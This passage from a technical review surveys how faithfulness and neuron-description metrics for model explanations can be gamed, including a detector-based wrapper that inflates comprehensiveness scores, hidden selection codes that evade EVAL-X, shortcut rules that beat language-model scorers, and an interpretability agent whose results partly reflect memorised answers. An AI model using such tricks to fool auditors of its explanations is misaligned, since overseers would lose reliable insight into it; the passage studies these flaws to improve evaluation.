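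## Can a faithfulness score rise while the explanation stays the same?

An X-hacker picks a model that yields a convenient explanation, but one can also alter a model so that the same explanation scores better. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) shows this for two of the most widely used measures of faithfulness. On a collection of film reviews, one score rose from 0.18 to 0.89 while the model's answers and the words highlighted as important stayed the same.

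### Deleting the highlighted words

Both measures come from ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers that Jay DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020. The idea is that if some words mattered to the answer, deleting them should lower the model's confidence, and keeping only those words should preserve it. Let *x* be the full text, *e* the highlighted words and *f* the probability that the model gives to the label it chose for the full text. Then

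comprehensiveness = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *e*)

sufficiency = *f*(*e*) − *f*(*x*)

Higher is better for both. DeYoung and colleagues originally subtracted in the opposite order for sufficiency, so in many papers lower sufficiency is better.

Suppose a model is 0.7 confident that "I like this movie. The acting is great" is a positive review, and 0.4 confident without the highlighted words. Comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. For this review it could be at most 0.7, if deleting the highlighted words reduced the model's confidence to 0. Sufficiency could be at most 0.3, if the highlighted words alone made the model certain. The two scores can therefore never add up to more than 1.

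Nothing in either formula requires the model to treat the shortened text as it treats a normal review.

### A wrapper around the model

A review with a tenth of its words missing, or with only that tenth left, looks different from a normal review. Hsia and colleagues trained a second model, the detector, to identify such reviews. They trained it on three versions of each training review: complete, highlighted words only, and everything except the highlighted words. The detector learned to distinguish the versions and, for the incomplete ones, to predict the label the original model had given the full review. With two labels, this gives five categories, one for complete reviews and two for each incomplete version.

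They then put a wrapper around the original model. If the detector classifies the input as a complete review, the wrapper passes the input to the original model and returns that model's answer. If the detector classifies it as the highlighted words from a positive review, the wrapper returns "positive" with full confidence. If the detector classifies it as the leftover words from a positive review, the wrapper gives "positive" a probability of 0.

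Hsia and colleagues tried this with four ways of highlighting words. Attention highlights the words with the largest attention weights, and Integrated Gradients is the text version of the saliency method for images. LIME deletes many random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the changes in confidence. The fourth picks words at random. These are the results for the film reviews:

| Highlighting method | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Sufficiency, original | Sufficiency, wrapped |
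|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.06 | 0.12 |

Sufficiency changed little because it had little room to improve. The original model was already 85.8% confident, on average, when it saw only the highlighted words. Comprehensiveness had plenty of room to rise because the model was still 77.7% confident when it saw only the other words.

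With the wrapper, random highlights had higher comprehensiveness than every unwrapped method. Hsia and colleagues print the same figures for random highlights on a second dataset, so one set may be a copying error, but the result also held on the three remaining datasets. The detector was right only 85% to 94% of the time on the film reviews, so the trick works even when the detector is imperfect. On two other datasets, the wrapped model's predictions got slightly worse, presumably because the detector mistook some complete texts for incomplete ones.

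The scores are correct about how the wrapped model treats fragments, since it does lose confidence when the highlighted words disappear. But people who read an explanation want to know why the model gave its answer to the whole review. That answer still comes from the original model, for which deleting the random words made almost no difference (0.01). The case is less clear for LIME, which builds its explanation by running the model on incomplete texts, because the wrapper could interfere with that process. Attention and random highlights don't have this problem.

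Someone would have to build such a wrapper on purpose, so it matters most where a company submits both a model and its explanations to an outside auditor, or where researchers compete on a public ranking. Hsia and colleagues argue that a benchmark is useful only if people who try hard to score well on it make real progress. With the wrapper, they can reach nearly the best possible score without improving any explanation.

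### EVAL-X and hidden codes

Some classifiers have two parts: a selector that picks a few words from the text, and a predictor that gives the answer from those words alone. The selected words can be a poor explanation even though the predictor receives nothing else. If both parts train together, the selector can compute the answer itself and encode it in its selection, for example by picking a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one.

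*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), by Neil Jethani and colleagues, introduced EVAL-X to catch such codes. EVAL-X is a separate model trained to predict the true labels from texts with random words missing. The researchers then show it only the selected words. Since it never learned the code, a comma should give it almost no information about the label, and its accuracy should fall well below the classifier's.

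Hsia and colleagues found two codes that EVAL-X fails to detect. They counted a code as detected if accuracy fell by more than 10%. For the first code, they ran the original classifier to get its answer, then highlighted the words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data. The choice of words depended on nothing about the model except its answer. With ten words highlighted, EVAL-X was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the classifier, so the code narrowly went undetected. With five words, accuracy was 77.6%, low enough for the code to be detected.

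The second attack uses EVAL-X itself. If the classifier predicts "positive", the attacker looks for any single word in the review that makes EVAL-X predict "positive" and highlights it. An attacker with a copy of EVAL-X can match the classifier's accuracy exactly. To test the attack without a copy, Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations of EVAL-X and chose the words by a vote among them. Neither of their two measures detected the attack once the highlights reached 50 words.

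The first attack is arguably less of a failure than it sounds. A word like "superb", unlike a comma, is real evidence that a review is positive, so EVAL-X should score it as informative. But the classifier may not have used the word, and EVAL-X can't detect this because it never runs the classifier on the selected words.

### Inputs the model has never seen

The wrapper exploits a weakness that ordinary models also have. A classifier learns from complete texts or photographs, so its training does little to determine how it handles incomplete ones. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in images in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and a network's accuracy fell from 76.68% on normal photographs to 0.5% on the damaged ones. New networks trained on photographs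 damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to recognise the objects was therefore still there, and the first network failed mainly because it had never seen such pictures.

A large fall in confidence after someone deletes the "important" pixels is therefore hard to interpret. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this argument needs more care. They point out that, for any particular trained model, replacing the features clearly caused the fall. They think the problem is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but the model's behaviour on strange inputs depends heavily on other things, such as its random initial weights.

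They give the example of a model that learns to label single words as positive or negative. To measure the importance of "great", a researcher replaces it with a blank token. The blank never appeared in the model's training data, so the model's response to it is more or less arbitrary. If the model rates the blank 90% positive, "great" will seem unimportant, but if it rates the blank 10% positive, "great" will seem decisive. Two models that learned exactly the same thing about "great" could therefore get opposite explanations.

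### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a fix called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). For each saliency method, they delete the pixels it ranks highest from every training and test image, train new networks from scratch on the altered images and measure their accuracy. Lower accuracy indicates a better method, because the deleted pixels carried more of the information. Since the new networks were trained on images with deleted pixels, a fall in accuracy should mean that information is missing.

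"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" first used artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, to test the effect of retraining. It removed features according to a deliberately wrong ranking that put the useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the wrong ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until the useful features began to disappear. The paper then tested 18 versions of saliency methods on three large image collections, training five networks for each condition. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided BackProp all did worse than choosing pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy copies of a map, did far better than random.

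Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the new networks are not the network the maps are supposed to explain, but they argue that if accuracy falls, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives a counterexample. In a simplified version, an image has two pixels, the label always equals the first, and a badly trained network uses only the second. A faithful map marks the second pixel. ROAR deletes that pixel, the new network predicts the label from the first, and accuracy is perfect, which gives the map the worst possible score. A map that always marks the first pixel, whatever the original network does, gets the best possible score.

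Song and colleagues also found that ROAR gives better scores to blurry maps. On photographs of birds, they deleted half the pixels, either scattered at random or in one random rectangle. Neither choice depended on a model. Accuracy after retraining was 71% with scattered pixels and 28% with the rectangle, probably because a network can guess a missing pixel from its neighbours but can't recover a bird hidden by the rectangle. They also ran the test on saliency maps smoothed with two different filters. Smoothing can't add information about the network, because it uses only the map. Yet it improved the average ROAR score in 74 of 81 comparisons with one filter and in 76 with the other. Smoothing improved scores slightly more often under ROAD, a later version meant to remove such distortions.

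These counts show the direction of the effect, and some of the improvements were small. But *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported a similar effect. Its saliency method scored slightly below GradCAM on ROAR until the researchers smoothed its maps, which made the two about equal. Blurriness may also explain part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues reported that these two methods tended to delete whole objects, while other methods deleted scattered pixels.

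### Training on incomplete texts

Hase and colleagues prefer to fix the model they want to explain. During training, they add a second copy of each text that keeps a random 5% to 50% of its words and has the same label, so the model has already seen incomplete texts when it is tested on them. Accuracy on complete texts fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets, and accuracy on incomplete ones rose by as much as 22.9 points. The method of deletion also mattered much less than it did for ordinary models, where cutting words out or replacing them with a blank token or zeros could give noticeably different results.

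On a dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the best of many random highlightings had a comprehensiveness of 0.56 for ordinary models and 0.32 for models trained on incomplete texts. Hase and colleagues take such differences as evidence that unfamiliar inputs had inflated the scores of ordinary models, since it is easier to find a deletion that pushes their confidence to an extreme. That is probably part of the reason, but training on incomplete texts also makes a model less dependent on any particular word, so deleting words should change its confidence less even if the scores were perfectly accurate.

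Hase and colleagues also say they can't guarantee that this repair removes every influence of the random starting weights. The repair requires control over training, so an auditor who receives a finished model can't use it without producing a different model. A company that trained on incomplete texts could still add Hsia's wrapper afterwards, because a detector can tell a fragment from a complete review regardless of how the underlying model was trained.

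### Searching for the best score

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the fact that people can optimise these scores. Researchers usually invent a method such as LIME, test it on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and report that it beats earlier ones. Zhou and Shah ask why, if the scores measure quality, researchers don't search directly for the explanation that scores highest.

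They did this for a model that classifies film-review sentences, which average 19 words. Trying every ranking of the words would take far too long, so they used beam search. It tries each word as the most important, keeps up to 100 of the best choices, tries every second word for each, keeps the best 100 again, and continues until all the words are ranked. The search maximized comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, both averaged over every number of words removed or kept. Sufficiency was in its original form, where lower is better.

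| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Share of words deleted before the answer changes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 25.2% |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 28.1% |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 36.1% |
| Deleting one word at a time | 0.509 | 0.040 | 40.6% |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 72.3% |

The search took slightly less time than LIME. It was bound to do well on the first two columns because it was optimized for those scores, but Zhou and Shah worried about Goodhart's law and checked whether the explanations had overfitted to the target. The last column is one such check, since the search was not optimized for it. On two other scores the search was competitive but did not come first. On a fourth, random explanations came first, and Zhou and Shah concluded that the score itself was flawed. They also shuffled the word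 rankings slightly, reasoning that an explanation that relied on chance quirks of the model would then score much worse. The search's explanations worsened a little faster than the others on some scores, but mostly stayed ahead.

In their most independent check, they gave the sentences random labels and added words that revealed the label, such as "terrible" or "excellent", so that a model could succeed only by using the added words. The search and LIME both ranked these words at the top every time. When they added a whole sentence only to the texts with one label, the search put 92% of the added words in the top places and LIME put 84% there. When they added a sentence to the texts with each label, LIME did better, with 72% to the search's 67%. The search also did slightly worse than SHAP when the clue was a choice between small words such as "a" and "the". Zhou and Shah suspect that this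 is because comprehensiveness and sufficiency are measured only by deleting words, and deleting "the" doesn't turn it into "a".

Zhou and Shah say their results "largely dispel" the worry about Goodhart's law. That seems about right for their setting, though they studied mainly one model on one dataset, and most of their checks also delete words, so they have the same problem with unfamiliar inputs. They kept an ordinary model fixed and changed the explanation, while Hsia and colleagues kept the explanation fixed and changed the model. A developer with no reason to deceive anyone could sensibly use the search to study their own classifier, but the same scores would be a poor basis for comparing models that other people submit.

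Hase and colleagues also tried searching, by testing up to 1,000 random sets of words and keeping the best. This gave better sufficiency than LIME in nine of ten comparisons. They recommend optimising these scores, but only for models that have trained on incomplete texts.

### Settings that change the winner

Even when the model and explanations are fixed, a faithfulness score depends on how the test is run. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) compared three saliency methods by deleting pixels in order of importance and measuring the area under the curve of the model's confidence. A lower area is better because it means confidence fell early. On images of handwritten digits, with deleted pixels replaced by random noise, the plain gradient came first with 20.23 and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) last with 25.19. With blurring instead of noise,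 LRP came first with 19.31 and the gradient scored 22.96. Researchers commonly use both noise and blurring, and there is no correct explanation to show which is right.

Wickstrøm and colleagues then tested whether a researcher could make a chosen method win by picking the evaluation settings, and found that this worked on some datasets but not others. They allowed three ways of replacing pixels, three sizes for the group of pixels deleted at each step, and either normalised or raw importance values, which makes 18 combinations. On chest x-rays, each of the three methods came first under at least one combination. On the digits, either LRP or the gradient could win. On pictures of clothing and on ImageNet, the gradient won whichever method they tried to favour, although its lead sometimes shrank.

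They propose ranking the methods under every combination of settings and reporting the average rank. Over all four datasets, LRP and a version of SHAP ranked nearly level and the gradient ranked last, although it had ranked first on three of the four with the standard settings. Averaging makes it harder to hide a convenient choice of settings, but it takes far more computation. Someone also still has to decide which settings to include, and adding several that favour one method would improve its average rank.

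### Do the measures agree?

The weaknesses of any one measure would matter less if different measures usually ranked the same method first. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a 2020 finding by Richard Tomsett and colleagues that several popular measures correlate weakly, and that the method ranked first on one often comes last on another. More recent evidence is mixed. *DocXEval* (2026), which compares explanations of models that read documents, found moderate correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 between one measure and several others, while two measures correlated with none of the others. Researchers still use two scores to decide which method is best. For example, *CID* (2025) calls its new method the more faithful one on two datasets based on comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

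Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that such disagreements can arise without any measurement error. In their example, rescaled here to probabilities, a model has four input features, A to D, and is certain of its answer when all four are present. Deleting A alone lowers its confidence by 0.60, B by 0.15, C by 0.10 and D by 0.05. But the features interact, so deleting two can lower confidence by much more than the sum of their separate effects. Three explanations each choose a different pair as most important. Infidelity, the third measure, is the average squared error from using the explanation's numbers to predict the effect of deleting each feature.

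| Most important pair | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | −0.95 | 0.70 |
| B and C | 0.064 | −0.65 | 0.75 |
| C and D | 0.070 | −0.70 | 0.95 |

Each explanation scores better on one of the measures. The first perfectly predicts the effect of every single deletion, yet A and B together leave the model only 5% confident. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures test different claims. Highlighting two words could mean that the answer depends on them or that they are enough to produce it, and the reader can't tell which from the highlight alone. They therefore think an evaluator should first decide what the explanation is supposed to claim, given its use, and then choose the measure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends reporting several measures along with their disagreements,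 which is good practice but leaves the reader to decide which to believe.

Shanklin and colleagues apply their approach to the notices in which American lenders must state their main reasons for refusing credit. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with a form of SHAP, which divides a joint effect equally between the factors responsible. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds any alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. This method gives the first two factors 2 points each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and recent applications. But correcting either of the first two factors would remove all 4 points. If the record of heavy credit use were a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

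Ranking each factor by the effect of correcting it alone would solve this case but fail in another. If the lender adds a single penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor would appear to matter.

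## Do scores for written descriptions of neurons test the descriptions?

When an explanation highlights words, a natural test is to delete them. A written description of a neuron has no highlighted words to delete, so researchers test how well it predicts where the neuron will be active. Language models now make most of these predictions, because nobody could check hundreds of thousands of neurons, or millions of SAE latents, by hand.

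### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023), they ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word) through GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, they showed GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations and asked for a short description.

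They then scored the description by simulation. GPT-4 read the description and ten excerpts, five with very high activations and five chosen at random, and predicted the neuron's activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the real activations *a* and the simulated ones *s*:

*r* = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*s* − *s̄*) / √[ Σ(*a* − *ā*)² · Σ(*s* − *s̄*)² ]

where *ā* and *s̄* are averages and the sums run over every token in all ten excerpts. Suppose the text is just "We met on Tuesday evening" and the neuron's activations are 0, 0, 0, 8 and 2. A simulator that has read "days of the week" might predict 0, 0, 0, 10 and 0, which gives *r* = 60/√(48 × 80) ≈ 0.97. If it had put the 10 on "evening" instead, *r* would be 0.

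In its announcement of the work, OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. More than 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI called most of these neurons "not very interesting".

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the scorer has to make a prediction for every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) proposed tests for SAE latents that need less compute. Because a latent is inactive on nearly all text, they thought a description should mainly separate text where the latent is active from text where it isn't. In detection, a language model reads the description and a passage and judges whether the latent is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, the model judges whether marked tokens in the passage fit the description.

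One of their examples uses the description "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". In detection, the right answer is yes for a passage about the "Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski" and no for one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. In fuzzing, the right answer is yes for the Gronkowski passage if "tight end" is marked, and no for a sentence about football coaches with "about" and "men" marked.

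A common way to score such answers is

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active examples accepted + share of inactive examples rejected)

If a scorer accepts 18 of 20 active examples and rejects 4 of 5 inactive ones, its balanced accuracy is ½ × (0.90 + 0.80) = 0.85. A scorer that accepts every example gets only 0.5, even though it is right on 20 of the 25.

Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 latents with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, would cost about $590 by detection, $680 by fuzzing and at least $3,600 by simulation. They also asked people to rate how well 81 descriptions fitted particular passages. Fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with these ratings, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

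The three scores for a single description can differ sharply. One latent, described as active on web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The simulation scorer had to predict which parts of an address would activate the latent, while the fuzzing scorer mostly had to tell marked web addresses from marked ordinary words. Fuzzing scores therefore depend on how the inactive examples look, and a scorer may recognise those without the description.

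### Rules that never read the description

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) tested this on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores descriptions of SAE latents and the scorers' individual answers. Chen took 500 random latents from an SAE for GPT-2 small and 1,001 stored fuzzing runs, nearly all by Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B. Each active example is a window of 17 tokens around the point where the latent is most active, so in 91.3% of them the peak falls on the ninth token. The program that prepares the examples marks the most active tokens, which almost always include the ninth, but in inactive examples it marks random tokens, which rarely do.

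A rule that outputs "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked, without using the description or the text, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language models, which were given both, averaged 0.838.

Chen had to reconstruct the marks because Neuronpedia doesn't store them. The stored activations determine the marks in active examples. In inactive examples, the positions depend on a random seed, which Chen inferred from the program's current code. If the seed is wrong, the result is weaker. With random positions in those examples, the rule would score 0.880 on average, and its lead over the language models could be due to chance (p = 0.16).

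The second cue avoids this problem because it uses only the number of marks. In active examples, the program marks tokens whose activation is at least 30% of the peak. In inactive examples, it marks as many tokens as have any activation in an average active example. Inactive examples therefore get more marks, an average of 3.6 in the GPT-2 examples compared with 1.9 for active ones. All the inactive examples for a latent have the same number of marks, so a rule can classify examples with that number as inactive and all others as active.

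The third cue is in the data that OpenAI released for its simulation scores. For each neuron, the five excerpts with the highest activations come first and the random ones follow. Chen tried predicting constant activity throughout the first five and none in the rest:

| Data | Rule | Score of the rule | Score of the language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, 500 latents in GPT-2 small | Yes if the centre token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
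| Fuzzing, the same latents | Yes unless the number of marks is the one used for inactive examples | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Fuzzing, 12 latents in Gemma 2 2B | The same | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Simulation, 400 neurons in GPT-2 XL | Active in the first five excerpts only | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The first three rows give balanced accuracy and the last gives correlation. The Gemma examples are longer and their peak can be anywhere, so the centre rule scored only 0.552 on them, but the number of marks still revealed the answer.

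None of this shows that the language models relied on these clues. GPT-4 never saw the order of OpenAI's excerpts. In fuzzing, the centre mark pointed to the wrong answer on only 16 of the examples Chen checked for each scorer. The language models usually answered those correctly, but 16 examples are too few to show whether they relied on the marks, and they also tended to do better on latents where the number of marks was a good clue. Paulo and colleagues had found that descriptions assigned to the wrong latents had a median fuzzing score of 0.51, compared with about 0.76 for the real ones. A scorer that used only the marks would have done equally well with both.

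The cues make it impossible to judge a score by its size alone. Counting marks gets 0.97, for example, so a score of 0.84 is less impressive than it sounds. Chen proposes treating a score as evidence for a description only if it beats the best rule that ignores the description and drops to that rule's level or below when another latent's description is swapped in.

To test whether a scorer could meet this standard, Chen built a control from ordinary web text. It covered 49 latents and used 64-token windows, some cut so that the latent's peak activation could fall anywhere in them and others chosen at random. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Its simulated activations had a correlation of 0.331 with the real ones when it was given the real descriptions, and 0.013 when it was given shuffled ones. The best rule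 based on position alone got 0.015. An open model with 8 billion parameters got 0.194 with the real descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones. The descriptions therefore contain information about the latents, though a correlation of 0.331 is modest.

Jev had averaged 0.478 for the same latents on Neuronpedia's short windows. The longer windows differ in other ways too, so the cue may not explain the whole drop. If the cue raised every latent's score equally, comparisons between latents would still be valid. Chen tested this and did not find that the cue changed the ranking. The rank correlation between Jev's scores on the two sets of windows was 0.732, higher than the 0.512 between its Neuronpedia scores and the centre rule's. The test covered only one scorer and 49 latents, and Chen notes that it might have missed a partial change in the ranking.

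The cues are a bigger problem when someone trains a model on the data. Chen trained a small network on Neuronpedia's windows to predict which tokens would be active, and it scored 0.526 on new latents. The same network trained without descriptions scored 0.438, or 83% as much. On ordinary web text, the version with descriptions fell to 0.193. A developer who picked scorers by their results on the original windows would mostly be selecting for how well they had learned where the peak is.

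### Descriptions that are too broad

A scorer can read the description carefully and still approve one that is far too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron is active on the first three, so the right description is "pet".

| Description | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
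|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall is the share of the activating pictures that fit the description, and precision is the share of the fitting pictures that activate the neuron. Intersection over union divides the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the neuron by the number that do at least one of these. If a neuron activates for all pets and nothing else, "animal" gets the same recall as "pet" even though it is too broad, and "dog" gets the same precision as "pet" even though it is too narrow. Researchers who show people a neuron's top examples and ask whether the description fits them are measuring only recall.

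Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests of the metrics. Both start with the correct labels for a neuron, which mark whether each input fits the concept. The missing-labels test removes half of the positive labels at random, and the extra-labels test adds random positive labels until there are twice as many. Either change makes the description worse, so a sound metric should score it lower. A metric passes if its score falls for more than 90% of neurons in every version of both tests.

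Only five of the 18 metrics examined passed: ordinary correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Balanced accuracy failed. On real neurons, adding extra labels lowered it noticeably in only 54% of cases.

Most neurons and latents are rarely active, so a description that is too broad can still score well. Suppose a latent is active on 10 passages out of 10,000, and its description fits those 10 plus another 10, making it twice as broad as it should be. F1 drops from 1 to 0.67. But the description still correctly rules out 9,980 of the 9,990 inactive passages, so balanced accuracy drops only to 0.9995. A detection test that used 100 randomly chosen inactive passages would have about a 90% chance of missing the error. Paulo and colleagues recognised this weakness and suggested taking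 inactive examples from latents with similar directions, which would be much harder to distinguish from the active ones.

Correlation also failed when Oikarinen and colleagues calculated it as Bills and colleagues had, with half the inputs chosen for their high activations. It detected extra labels for 60% of real neurons, compared with 99.9% when they sampled inputs evenly. They also measured how reliably each metric scored right descriptions above wrong ones, using neurons whose function they knew, such as those that output a classifier's labels. Correlation got 0.88 with even sampling and 0.66 with Bills and colleagues' sampling, where 1 is perfect.

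Adding labels at random is an artificial way to make a description too broad, but Oikarinen and colleagues got nearly the same results when they replaced concepts with real broader categories. The harder problem is that an even sample has to be very large to include enough activations of a rare latent, which is why researchers started choosing active examples.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) had already found many overly broad descriptions among OpenAI's best. In the simplest example, a neuron responds only to "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". The description is wrong about one of the two years, but simulation can reveal this only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five will. If none does, the description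 can get a perfect score.

To test real descriptions, Huang and colleagues randomly chose 300 that had scored at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fitted each description, put these into sentences, and checked whether the neuron was active on the listed words and phrases. They also collected text on which the neuron was active and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fitted the description. On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the text that fitted their descriptions, and the descriptions fitted 50% of the text that activated the neurons, for an F1 of 0.56. For example, a neuron described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

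The real descriptions did far better than descriptions paired with random neurons, which had an F1 of 0. The test was also stricter than the original claim, because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, while OpenAI said only that these descriptions account for most of a neuron's strongest activity. Some of the text that the descriptions missed may have activated the neurons only weakly. But that wouldn't explain why the neurons were not active at all on 36% of the text that fit their descriptions.

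Descriptions can also err in the other direction, depending on which examples the writer is given. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent that is active on buffers of all kinds, but also on "buff" and on the television series *Buffy*. Given only the strongest examples, Llama wrote a description about things that separate or protect, which scored 0.80 on fuzzing. Given examples from across the whole range of activity, it wrote one that included the slang and the series, which scored 0.95. For another latent, though, the wider range produced a vague description about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57, while the strongest examples produced one about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89.

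A description's wording can be too vague to test. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues also ask whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" means that the neuron should respond to question marks. The description doesn't make this clear, so two scorers may guess differently.

### What a neuron does to the output

All of these scores concern when a neuron is active. A description could capture that perfectly and still leave out what the neuron contributes to the model's answer. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that makes the model more likely to say "John" when the prompt concerns either of two unrelated topics: who wrote one of the Gospels, or the password-cracking program John the Ripper. An automated description of the neuron's activity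 doesn't mention the name.

Huang and colleagues tested whether descriptions identify neurons that affect the output. Suppose a neuron represents years. If its activation while the model reads "The year after 2023 is" is replaced with its activation from "The year after 2000 is", the model should answer "2001". They never found a single neuron for which this worked, so they also swapped the activations of large groups of neurons. For each layer and concept, they picked the neurons whose descriptions best matched the concept and compared them with neurons picked at random. The two groups had about the same effect on most tasks, and only descriptions about numbers did better than chance.

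Single neurons may have failed mainly because a model like GPT-2 XL can spread a concept over many neurons, rather than because the descriptions were flawed. That explains the failure of the groups less well. The swaps worked far better when Huang and colleagues picked neurons by how closely their activity tracked the concept in the test sentences, so the descriptions had missed neurons with causal influence. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect.

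Paulo and colleagues tried to fix this with an intervention score. They strengthen a latent while the model writes, then measure how much the resulting text helps another language model guess the description. In Gemma 2 9B, one latent makes the model write words associated with reputation, but no simple description covers the text that activates it. Its detection score was 0.6, not far above chance. Across many latents, those with lower fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. A researcher who discarded every latent with a low fuzzing score would lose some of the latents whose effects are easiest to describe.

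### Agents that write explanations

Newer systems plan and run experiments and revise their hypotheses, rather than only describing examples that someone else has selected. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built such an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 and tested it on six circuits that people had already analysed, including the circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John. The agent received a list of the components in each circuit and had to work out what each one did. It could see which words an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) drew on, translate a component's output into likely next words, and replace activations with those from other prompts. It requested experimental results an average of 14.2 times per component.

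GPT-5 then compared the agent's explanations with the published ones. The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than a simpler system in which Claude saw a fixed set of results once and answered immediately. Haklay and colleagues looked into why, and came to doubt that comparing explanations with published ones was a sound way to evaluate the agent.

The first problem was the human answer key. Researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, as a "previous-token" head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support that label. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages from a large text collection, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The label could still be reasonable for the sentences in the original study, since a head can behave differently on other text. But an agent that described the head more carefully would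 score lower for disagreeing with the label. In another circuit, several heads labelled as fetching the contents of a box also did not do so consistently.

Claude had also memorised some of the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the Mary-and-John circuit, it listed the heads by number and their published roles. One explanation from the simpler system used the original researchers' term "name mover". GPT-5, the judge, had also memorised the circuit. Claude did not recall the findings for a circuit that tracks which object is in which box, but it guessed an algorithm close to the published one without running any experiments. Researchers have only a few well-known circuits to test on, so they can mistake a good guess for a discovery.

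To find out how much the systems relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with shuffled ones. Scores on the Mary-and-John circuit stayed about the same until shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply. Memory alone can't explain the scores, because shuffling the results would not have affected it. The scores may have held steady at first because Claude filled the gaps from memory, or because the real pattern was still visible through the noise.

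Haklay and colleagues propose a replacement that needs no answer key. Circuit analyses usually sort heads into groups that do the same job. If two heads really do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's predictions. For every pair, the researchers first exchange the weights that decide where a head attends, then separately those that decide what information it passes on, and average the changes in the predictions. This gives a distance between the two heads. They then compute a silhouette score for each head:

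silhouette = (*b* − *w*) / max(*w*, *b*)

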